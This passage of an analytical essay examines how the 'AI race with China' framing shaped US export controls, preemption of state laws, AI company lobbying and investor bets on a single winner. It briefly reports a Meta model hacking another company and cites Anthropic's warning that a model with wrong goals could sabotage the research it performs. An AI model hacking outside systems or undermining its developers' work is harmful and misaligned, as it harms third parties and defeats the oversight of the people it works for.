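The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made AGI the stated goal. The commission advises Congress on relations with China and has no power to spend money. The first of the report's 32 recommendations, quoted by MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

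In the recommendation, AGI is something a country acquires at a particular moment, like a bomb, but the definition makes that moment hard to identify. AGI would be "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match people in every domain without surpassing the best of them at any task, and it is unclear from the recommendation whether the program would then have succeeded. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim differently, as AI that surpasses anything China has created. By that standard, the United States could win with a system well short of AGI, and China could overtake it a month later.

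Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, explained the reasoning to Reuters, saying that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong, 2024). This is still a fairly careful claim about a national lead. The Manhattan Project comparison suggests a more decisive advantage, but the original project gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years.

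Helberg also said that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's nearly 800-page report does not support that claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, in the passages that recommend the American program. The commissioners may have had evidence they could not publish, but a proposal on this scale needed published evidence, and critics pointed out within hours that it was missing. At the time, Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

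Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes the commission's annual reports as a roadmap for Congress and finds a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. The incoming administration also wanted to outcompete China, but several of its most important advisers did not believe that AGI was close.

### Winning becomes a matter of exports

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that the AI race was very competitive. He said Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with the order without asking whether China would do the same.

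The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's statement that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". Four years earlier, Schmidt's commission had written that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". The plan's claim is again about a national lead, which it ties to the size of a country's AI ecosystem. Its opening lines assert the benefits of having the largest ecosystem without giving evidence.

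A race to the Moon ends with a landing, but Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that AGI may arrive as a gradual realization rather than a milestone. Sacks's version of victory, in which the world runs on American technology, is something officials could measure by counting chips sold, cloud contracts signed and countries using American models. But market share can be lost, so the winning country would have to keep defending it.

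The law professors Arbel and Tokson think that, because weapons spread, a lasting military victory would require conquering the competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or threatening it into permanent submission. They argue that if American leaders want any of these, voters should be told. Otherwise, "winning" means a somewhat better position for a while, which they think has some value but does not justify skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis.

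The Trump administration did not settle on one definition. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan doubted that AGI was imminent. Krishnan called the idea "effectively proven wrong" based on the models of 2025, a judgment that looks hasty now that models are much stronger. Vice President Vance feared that a pause would leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which is much closer to a claim about domination. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's case for racing did not depend on AGI being near. He ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because "speed wins", and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

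Diffusion also has two meanings in this debate. Sacks mostly meant selling American technology abroad. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, mean putting AI to work at home, in factories, ports and hospitals, where they think China may be years ahead. The United States could achieve the first without the second, supplying the chips and models for other countries' factories while its own firms used them badly.

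### Why the two definitions imply opposite chip policies

Export controls slow Chinese AI developers now, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to learn to make better chips. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens before they do.

Suppose export controls delay Chinese AI by two years but help China build chips as good as Nvidia's within ten. Someone who expects AGI in four years, and thinks the first country to get it will gain a decisive advantage, should accept that trade, because the delay comes when it matters and the Chinese chips arrive too late to change the outcome. But a two-year delay makes little difference to someone who expects AI to spread through the world economy over decades. They should refuse the trade, because it would create a competitor to the United States for every customer in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

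If winning means reaching AGI first, selling chips to a Chinese developer is a loss because it shortens China's lag. But the same sale is a gain if winning means that the world uses American technology, because it adds a customer and takes one away from Huawei. This is why Sacks could say that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, while officials who worried about AGI saw those chips as the one input China could not easily replace.

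Believers in AGI and supporters of chip exports disagree mostly about selling China chips, rather than the machines that make them. An official who wants China to keep buying American chips also has strong reason to stop it from making its own. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* called chipmaking equipment "a crucial chokepoint" and criticized American, Dutch and Japanese companies for still supplying it to China, a position both groups could accept.

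Sacks's argument also does not affect the original reasons for the controls. If China's armed forces use advanced chips to model nuclear explosions, they will do so whether or not AGI is near. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also warned that China's mixing of civilian and military research made it hard to know who would end up with a chip. An official who rejects the AGI argument for controls still has to answer the military one, perhaps by arguing that China's armed forces need few chips and will get them anyway.

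The Trump administration loosened controls on chip exports but did not end them. In May 2025 it withdrew Biden's worldwide licensing system. It blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed them within months in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip but a generation behind the company's best. Klaassen and McDonald noted in January 2026 that restrictions on the most advanced technology remained. Selling older chips while withholding the newest closely resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022.

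### The race as an argument against state laws

The US Congress has passed little AI regulation, so states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that, without it, the United States would lose to China. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, had already said that America should "outrace" China in innovation rather than adopt European-style rules. Several AI companies used similar arguments to ask for federal law to override state law.

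The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, despite the argument about competition with China. The administration still discouraged state regulation in its Action Plan, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri identifies three conditions that this kind of argument depends on. The extra speed must produce a lasting lead, the rules must slow companies down meaningfully, and the lead must improve national security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it. Abiri rejects all three. He cites a measured gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and he thinks clear rules often help companies because uncertainty about liability holds back investment. The evidence that clear rules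 help comes largely from environmental regulation and may not apply to laws that would make a company delay a new model.

Supporters of a single national standard can argue for it without mentioning China. Companies can reasonably complain about having to follow fifty sets of state rules, which are a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. Citing competition with China makes the complaint sound more urgent, but the argument then depends on how much a few months matter in that competition.

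Short delays matter most to someone who expects AGI soon. If winning means worldwide adoption, they matter much less, and a reputation for safe products might even help sales. Klaassen and McDonald argue that Western countries will not deploy AI widely until the public trusts it, in which case safeguards would help those countries win. Yet the administration pressed hard against state laws even though its advisers had played down AGI, so the race argument did not depend on the belief that AGI was near, which would have strengthened it most.

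Politicians can also use race language to argue for regulation. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has warned that losing ground to China in AI would mean falling behind "everywhere", from the economy to education. When he launched a framework for AI legislation in 2023, he argued that China might leap ahead and write the rules itself, which is a reason for America to write some first. Biden said in his farewell address both that America must lead China in AI and that AI needed safeguards.

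### Counting the word "race"

Politicians use the phrase for such different ends that counting it reveals little about what they believe, though a count can show whether the language is spreading. *Mainframes*, a 2020 CSET study, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The framing was becoming more familiar mainly because people were writing more about AI. The study covers the reaction to China's 2017 plan but ends before ChatGPT, the chip controls and the Action Plan.

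The policy documents show why such counts can mislead. The executive summary from Schmidt's commission uses the word "race" three times, twice in the sentence that denies a likeness to the space race, and "competition" more than ten times. By 2025, "race" was in the title of the Action Plan. The word does not appear in Sullivan's speech or in the Commerce Department's explanation of the October 2022 controls, even though those controls did more than any of the other documents to restrict what China could buy.

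## What do AI companies say about the race, and when do they say it?

AI companies talk about a race with China mostly when they want something from the American government. At different times they have asked for money, military contracts, relief from copyright law, and both tighter and looser chip controls. Companies could follow this pattern whether they believe in the race or are just using it to sell, so a better test of sincerity is whether a company keeps making the argument when doing so loses it money.

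### OpenAI's pitch and its charter

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." *The New Yorker* reported this in 2026, and Landymore retells it in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project. China did publish its national AI plan in 2017, so Altman may have been exaggerating something real.

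OpenAI's leaders were also discussing what employees called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had suggested an international body for cooperation on AI safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed playing China, Russia and other powers against one another instead, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund the company because not funding it would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea after employees threatened to quit.

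OpenAI disputes this account. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as calling the description "ridiculous" and saying that staff at most discussed ways "to encourage cooperation between nations". *The New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time. If the magazine's account is right, it is strong evidence that the 2017 pitch was insincere, because people who dreaded a Chinese lead in AGI would be unlikely to consider selling the technology to Beijing. It is much weaker evidence of what the same people believe nine years later.

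In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter does not mention China.

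OpenAI could lose the whole prize by keeping that promise. But OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious enough and how close they are, so the promise requires nothing of it until it says the promise applies. In the charter, OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because it could not influence AGI through advocacy alone. In testimony to a House subcommittee the same year, OpenAI (2018) put more emphasis on the national interest, presenting work on ethics, jobs and the measurement of AI progress as ways to keep the United States "globally competitive".

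In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the promise as one way it had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat it. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement covers more situations than the old promise but commits OpenAI to less, because it specifies no trigger and does not require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman says the company is a much larger force than it was and will be open about changes to its principles.

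### The same argument against very different laws

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. When Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which the AI Now Institute quotes. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said a year later that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. Beijing has since taken tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

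In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills would harm national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organizations that were linked to or funded by the big technology companies. The following year a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" in opposing a federal privacy bill. The argument was nearly the same in each case, although a breakup and a privacy rule would affect AI research in quite different ways, if at all.

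Some speakers compare regulation to Chinese policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which examines the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes a warning given there against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". On this view, Congress should avoid strict rules because China has them. Sandberg had also wanted Congress to hold back, but because China was lenient.

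California's SB 1047 was a more direct test, because it would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their state assembly members. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

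The website's warning would have come true only if testing had delayed American developers by longer than their lead over China or driven them out of the business, and it is hard to see how testing alone would do either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest models, so the veto doesn't show that the message about China worked. The campaign is also weak evidence of what its funders believed, because a firm that invests in AI companies had good reason to oppose the bill anyway.

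### From one website to a hundred million dollars

The next campaigns were far larger. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to back state candidates who share its views.

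Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. He went further in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Kelly said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

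A hundred million dollars can have a large influence on state elections, but it is less than 1% of the $13 billion Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A donor who only wanted to avoid state laws could easily consider the money well spent, so the size of these donations is poor evidence that the donors fear China. Companies and executives with very different policy goals also paid for access to Trump. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the fund for his 2025 inauguration, as did Altman personally.

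### An advertisement and a wish list

The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI already sold to the American military and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that integrates new technology into warfare most quickly and effectively. His claim is about adopting technology rather than inventing AGI, and it favors a company that helps armed forces adopt AI.

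Two months later, when the administration was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI opened its submission with Trump's words about "global dominance" and wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI put China's general goal for 2030 in the same sentence as its own forecast that American companies were approaching AGI, so readers could easily mistake the Chinese goal for a plan to build AGI.

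According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. The company wanted faster data center construction and more government use of AI. Meyer's *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (2025) reports that it also asked for relief from state AI bills. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) adds that OpenAI urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

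The race justifies some of these requests better than others. More data centers would probably help the United States in any contest over AI. The copyright argument also has some logic, since a developer that can train on everything has an advantage over one that can't. But training on copyrighted work without paying for licenses would save OpenAI just as much money if China had no AI industry.

OpenAI also wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and cited DeepSeek as evidence. That makes the requests sound more urgent, but it also counts against the view that AI is winner-take-all. If a Chinese company could nearly catch up despite export controls, being ahead in 2025 had not made the United States impossible to catch.

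The wording also reflects the audience. The government had asked how to keep America dominant, so even an applicant with no views about China would have had reason to mention it. Altman took a similarly balanced position before the Senate that May, asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

### The same race, opposite advice about chips

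In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out the most developed strategy of any AI company leader, which he called an "entente" after a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would expand AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The group would then offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face the group's AI-equipped armed forces. Amodei has also warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

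Nvidia accepts that there is a contest, but it called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies turned toward exports partly because they had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls.

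Anthropic wants to keep chips from China while also supporting global AI governance that would need China's cooperation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) overstates the conflict when it calls this position incoherent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each tried to keep technology from the other, and a country that is ahead may get better terms. The main problem is that Amodei's entente strategy asks China to accept a permanent disadvantage or change its form of government, so a Chinese leader who believed in the strategy would have good reason to speed up AI development.

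### Zuckerberg's two-month lead

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argued that AI may be the most competitive industry in history. He said companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He therefore wanted the United States to build power plants and data centers faster, keep its chip controls, and avoid any policy that delays American models "even by a month". He also wanted fewer restrictions on training data and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

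*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Washington had also begun to interfere with model releases. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut down two new models three days after launch, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. Zuckerberg offered to give the government models that were still in training, so that officials could fix security weaknesses without delaying their release.

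The effect of the month's delay that worries Zuckerberg is easy to exaggerate. If every American model had to wait a month for review and no Chinese model did, a two-month American lead in released models would shrink to one month. It would not shrink again with each new model, because developers could train the next one during the review. Zuckerberg acknowledges that taking more time may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months.

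Distillation is a bigger problem for Zuckerberg's argument. If any developer is allowed to learn from whatever it can observe, Chinese developers are too, and that would shorten their lag. He answers that America cannot lead if it restricts only itself. This answer holds if Chinese companies will distill American models whatever the law says, but in that case a two-month lead is also very hard to protect.

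Zuckerberg takes seriously the possibility that one AI could dominate the world. He writes that a self-improving AI running on a small part of the world's computing power might become so efficient that it outmatched everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants several laboratories to keep up with one another, and he says Meta must devote enough computing power to recursive self-improvement to stay competitive. OpenAI's charter similarly described a danger that only the leading companies could do much about. So a person can fear a single winner and oppose concentrated power, but still conclude that their own company should go faster.

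### "When the Chips Are Down"

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies as "power brokers" in the AI race. According to Lu's article in Transformer, the paper traces how the industry used the story of a race with China to promote policies on export controls, military partnerships and regulation. Lu's article follows that story from 2017 and compares what companies said with their contracts, donations and connections to officials.

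Lu describes two networks that used it for different ends. The first was the people and think tanks behind Biden's chip controls. Under Trump, influence moved to the second, people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, who preferred exports and lighter rules. For example, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the Trump appointee Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

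The contrast between the networks fits the view that accepting the race story does not commit anyone to a particular policy. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a history of companies that talked about China is not a record of how often they made the same requests without mentioning it. Researchers could find out by coding every submission on the AI Action Plan for its requests and its references to China, then checking whether the two are correlated.

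In earlier work that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. OpenAI's nearest competitors include Anthropic and Google, but a company can hardly ask Congress for help against another American company. Congress is much more receptive to requests for help against China.

### Belief or commercial interest?

If commercial interest decides what companies ask for, companies in different businesses should draw different policies from the same race. They do:

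| Policy | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip sales to China | Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers; Meta, which wants to slow foreign laboratories | Nvidia, which sells chips |
| Restrict Chinese AI models in the United States | OpenAI, which competes with them (it asked the government to consider a ban, in MLex's summary) | Meta, which plans to release more open-weight models |
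| Restrict distillation | Anthropic, which regards Chinese distillation of its models as theft, according to the Internet Governance Project | Meta, which says open-weight developers depend on it |

Most of these positions are predictable from how each company makes money. Meta's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is a partial exception, since a ban would remove some of its competitors. But Meta may worry that a government that bans one open-weight model could later ban Meta's own.

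Self-interest also explains the companies' choice of words. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any evidence. Fortune (2024) reports that JD Vance suspected OpenAI and Meta of calling for regulation because rules would keep new competitors out. Altman answered that OpenAI had itself been "the little up-and-comer very recently". If a company is acting selfishly both when it asks for rules and when it opposes them, nothing it says could count as sincere, so its sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements.

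In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop contractual limits on military use of its models, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms that Anthropic had refused. A company that cared about American military superiority above all else would presumably have accepted them too. The episode shows that Anthropic will lose business over a stated principle, which makes its other statements somewhat more believable, though the dispute was over military use and not anything Anthropic had said about China.

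In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei later said that cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The figure is his own, and he gave it during the dispute with the Pentagon, when he needed to show that Anthropic was patriotic. The company also had a commercial reason to keep its models away from firms that might distill them. Even so, few companies give up that much revenue just to support a slogan, and this decision is the clearest sign that an AI company means what it says about China.

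The other companies have given up less. Altman's 2017 claim looks like salesmanship, and Nvidia would argue for exports whatever it believed. OpenAI's and Meta's recent statements could be sincere, but each company would benefit from most of what it asks for. Belief and interest are also hard to separate in one person. Someone who thinks AI will decide the future is more likely to start an AI company, and would then find it pleasant to believe that the country's safety depends on the company's success.

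A company's claims about China can be true or false whether or not the company believes them. The officials who heard Altman's pitch in 2017 could check it without settling what he believed. They looked for the Chinese project he described and did not find one.

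## Why do investors bet on a single winner, and do AI markets produce one?

The claim that one company will capture the AI market is easier to test than the claims about countries and world domination, because rankings, prices and some revenue figures are public. By December 2026 no single company had won. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept overtaking one another, and cheaper models followed a few months behind. Investors still kept putting in more money. Much of that money could earn a return without a single winner, so the large sums are weaker evidence than they seem that investors expect one.

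### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic sought funding in early 2023, it was far behind OpenAI in revenue. Sacra's *Considering the advanced state of OpenAI, what opportunities exist for competitors* put OpenAI on track for more than $200 million that year, while Anthropic had very little. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which summarizes TechCrunch's report on the company's pitch deck. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model called "Claude-Next", which would be ten times more capable than the best AI of the day.

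The deck also gave investors a reason to hurry. In it, Anthropic predicted that nobody would be able to catch up with the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026. If that was right, an investor who waited until 2027 to see who was winning would be too late.

Anthropic wrote "companies", so it was not strictly predicting a single winner. It also left unclear who would be unable to catch up. If Anthropic meant everyone, including OpenAI, then even a company slightly behind in 2026 would stay behind. If it meant newcomers, it was predicting an oligopoly, in which a few companies keep pace with each other and nobody else can get in. For example, a newcomer might spend billions building the third-best model, and the leaders might then cut their prices on the day it launched. Either prediction would have helped Anthropic raise money, as long as investors believed it would be among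 the leaders.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic had told investors in 2023 that nobody would be able to catch the leaders of 2026, but in the filing Anthropic, by then one of those leaders, told them that it could still lose.

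The change may reflect legal caution more than a change of mind. Companies write pitch decks to attract money, but shareholders can sue over a risk left out of a prospectus, so companies list every risk they can think of there. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Still, one of those risks bears directly on the plan. Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage the work that is supposed to keep the company ahead.

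Even if Anthropic won the whole market, its shareholders might not receive monopoly profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of other people it affects. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board. Investors who buy the stock as a bet on a monopoly are therefore also betting that the founders and the trust will let Anthropic charge monopoly prices.

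Many investors accepted the terms. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion shortly before it first filed for an IPO, confidentially, in June (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion at $83 a share. According to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), the stock opened at $111.50 and traded as low as $73.85 a week later. The price fell by about a third without a comparable change in the structure of the AI industry, so it is a poor measure of how likely investors think a single winner is.

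### Why a company might spend even if nobody wins

Executives often say that spending too little on AI is more dangerous than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

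Suppose five firms each spend 100 on AI, and one of them will win a prize of 1,000. If their chances are equal, each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it can expect to receive 200 on average and gain 100 after subtracting what it spent. The investment is therefore a good bet for every firm, even though four of the five will lose everything they put in.

Now suppose no firm wins outright. The firms cut prices to take customers from one another, which shrinks the prize to 400, and they share it equally. Each has spent 100 and receives 80, so each loses 20. The technology may be just as useful as before, but customers get more of the benefit.

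A firm can justify heavy spending without being sure which of these worlds it is in. If it thinks the large prize has a one-in-six chance, it expects to break even, because it gains 100 in one case and loses 20 in each of the other five. At any higher chance, the spending is worthwhile. So a company that spends heavily might firmly believe in a single winner, or might think one is unlikely but possible.

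Overconfidence has a similar effect. If each of the five firms puts its own chance of winning at 40%, the estimates add up to 200%, so some must be too high. Each firm still expects to gain 300.

Established companies have two other reasons to spend on AI, and neither requires it to be winner-take-all. The first is to protect an existing business. Suppose a firm owns a business worth 50 that will disappear if it stays out of AI. Losing 20 on AI is then better than losing 50, even if the firm is certain that nobody will win. Google's search advertising is an obvious example of such a business. The second reason is one Pichai has given, that Alphabet could use any excess data centers for other things.

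Suppliers seem to have the safest position in the example. In both worlds, the five firms pay 500 to the companies that make chips, generate power and rent out data centers. An investor who has no idea which AI company will win can buy shares in these suppliers instead. But suppliers still depend on their customers' belief in a prize, because firms that have just lost 20 each will probably spend less next time.

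### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which he founded in 2024 and named after his essay series, is the best-known attempt to invest on ideas from the forums. Its public holdings were mostly in suppliers. TIKR, an investment research site, found no meaningful position in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta. The largest holdings included Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Sandisk, which makes memory chips. According to TIKR, his thesis is that shortages of electricity, storage and computing capacity hold AI back, rather than the quality of the models. If that is right, these companies will have customers whichever developer is ahead.

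Much of what outsiders know about Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund comes from a quarterly form called a 13F, on which large investment managers list their US-traded stocks and options. The form leaves out private companies, borrowed money and short sales, so its totals are easy to misread. At the end of March 2026 the fund reported $13.68 billion. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of this was put options on chip makers. These options gain value when the stock falls, and the form counts them at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually many times what they cost. Aschenbrenner was therefore betting on some suppliers and against others, or at least insuring himself against a fall in chip stocks.

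By the end of June, the fund's reported total had grown to $20.3 billion, with about 77% in five of its 24 positions, according to Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). The fund had also borrowed from banks to make larger bets. Then investors began to worry about the cost of the AI build-out. Supplier stocks plunged, while some software stocks the fund had bet against, such as Adobe, rose. The banks demanded more cash. The investment firm Citadel then bought the stocks the fund had acquired with borrowed money, according to Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy's *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (2026).

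Reports of its size before the sale range from "well over $20 billion" in that article to about $45 billion from BigGo Finance, which also reports that about $10 billion remained at the end of July. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, which left someone who invested $100 at the end of June with $35. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September, so $100 invested in January had grown to about $189. If both returns are right, the fund multiplied its investors' money about 5.4 times in the first half of the year (1.885 divided by 0.35).

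The fund's latest 13F lists only nine positions. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, describes a 92% loss of value in 2026, but this cannot be the fund's return if the letter to investors is accurate. The reported total also falls when a fund sells shares, and this fund had just sold most of its shares.

Aschenbrenner now also has a large bet on a model developer. Anthropic was the fund's biggest private holding before the public offering, and he told investors that even if he were starting from scratch he would make it the largest position "by some margin". He also forecasts that the leading AI companies will be earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If it kept growing at its latest rate of 47% a quarter, it would reach about $466 billion a year by the last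 quarter of 2027. Reaching $1 trillion would then take at least one other company of similar size, so he is probably forecasting several winners.

The fund's results are poor evidence about who wins in AI. It made a fortune when supplier stocks rose and nearly collapsed when they fell, and neither event depended on whether the best developer could stay ahead. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) points to the fund's borrowing as a cause. An investor who is right about AI can still run out of cash before prices reflect it. Aschenbrenner wrote that many of his predictions had come true and that he had also learned "how wrong we could be".

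### What would concentrate the market

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether ten people use it or a billion. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, and a company with one million customers has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less and attract still more customers. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to train one. These pressures usually leave an industry with a few large companies rather than one. For example, only a handful of firms make large passenger aircraft or the most advanced chips, and they still compete.

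A developer with many customers can also see which answers people reject and which coding tasks its agents fail to finish, and train its next model to do better. But the benefit probably shrinks as the data grows, since the company learns little from further complaints about the same mistake. Many business customers also refuse to let a developer train on their data.

AI that speeds up AI research would concentrate the market most, because it could make a lead grow by itself. Suppose the leader's best model doubles the speed of its research and a rival's model speeds up research 1.8 times. In one year the leader does two years' worth of work and the rival does 1.8, so the gap widens by about ten weeks of work at the old pace. The leader might then use its improved model to widen the gap faster the following year. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, describes a progression from chatbots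 that wrote short pieces of code to agents that take on hours of work. AI that builds its own successors without people is still in the future.

However, if the leader sells its best model, its rivals' engineers can use that model too, and the leader loses its advantage in research. If it keeps the model to itself, it gives up revenue that it needs for chips. Christiano had made much the same objection to Kokotajlo's secretive project years earlier.

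### What would spread it

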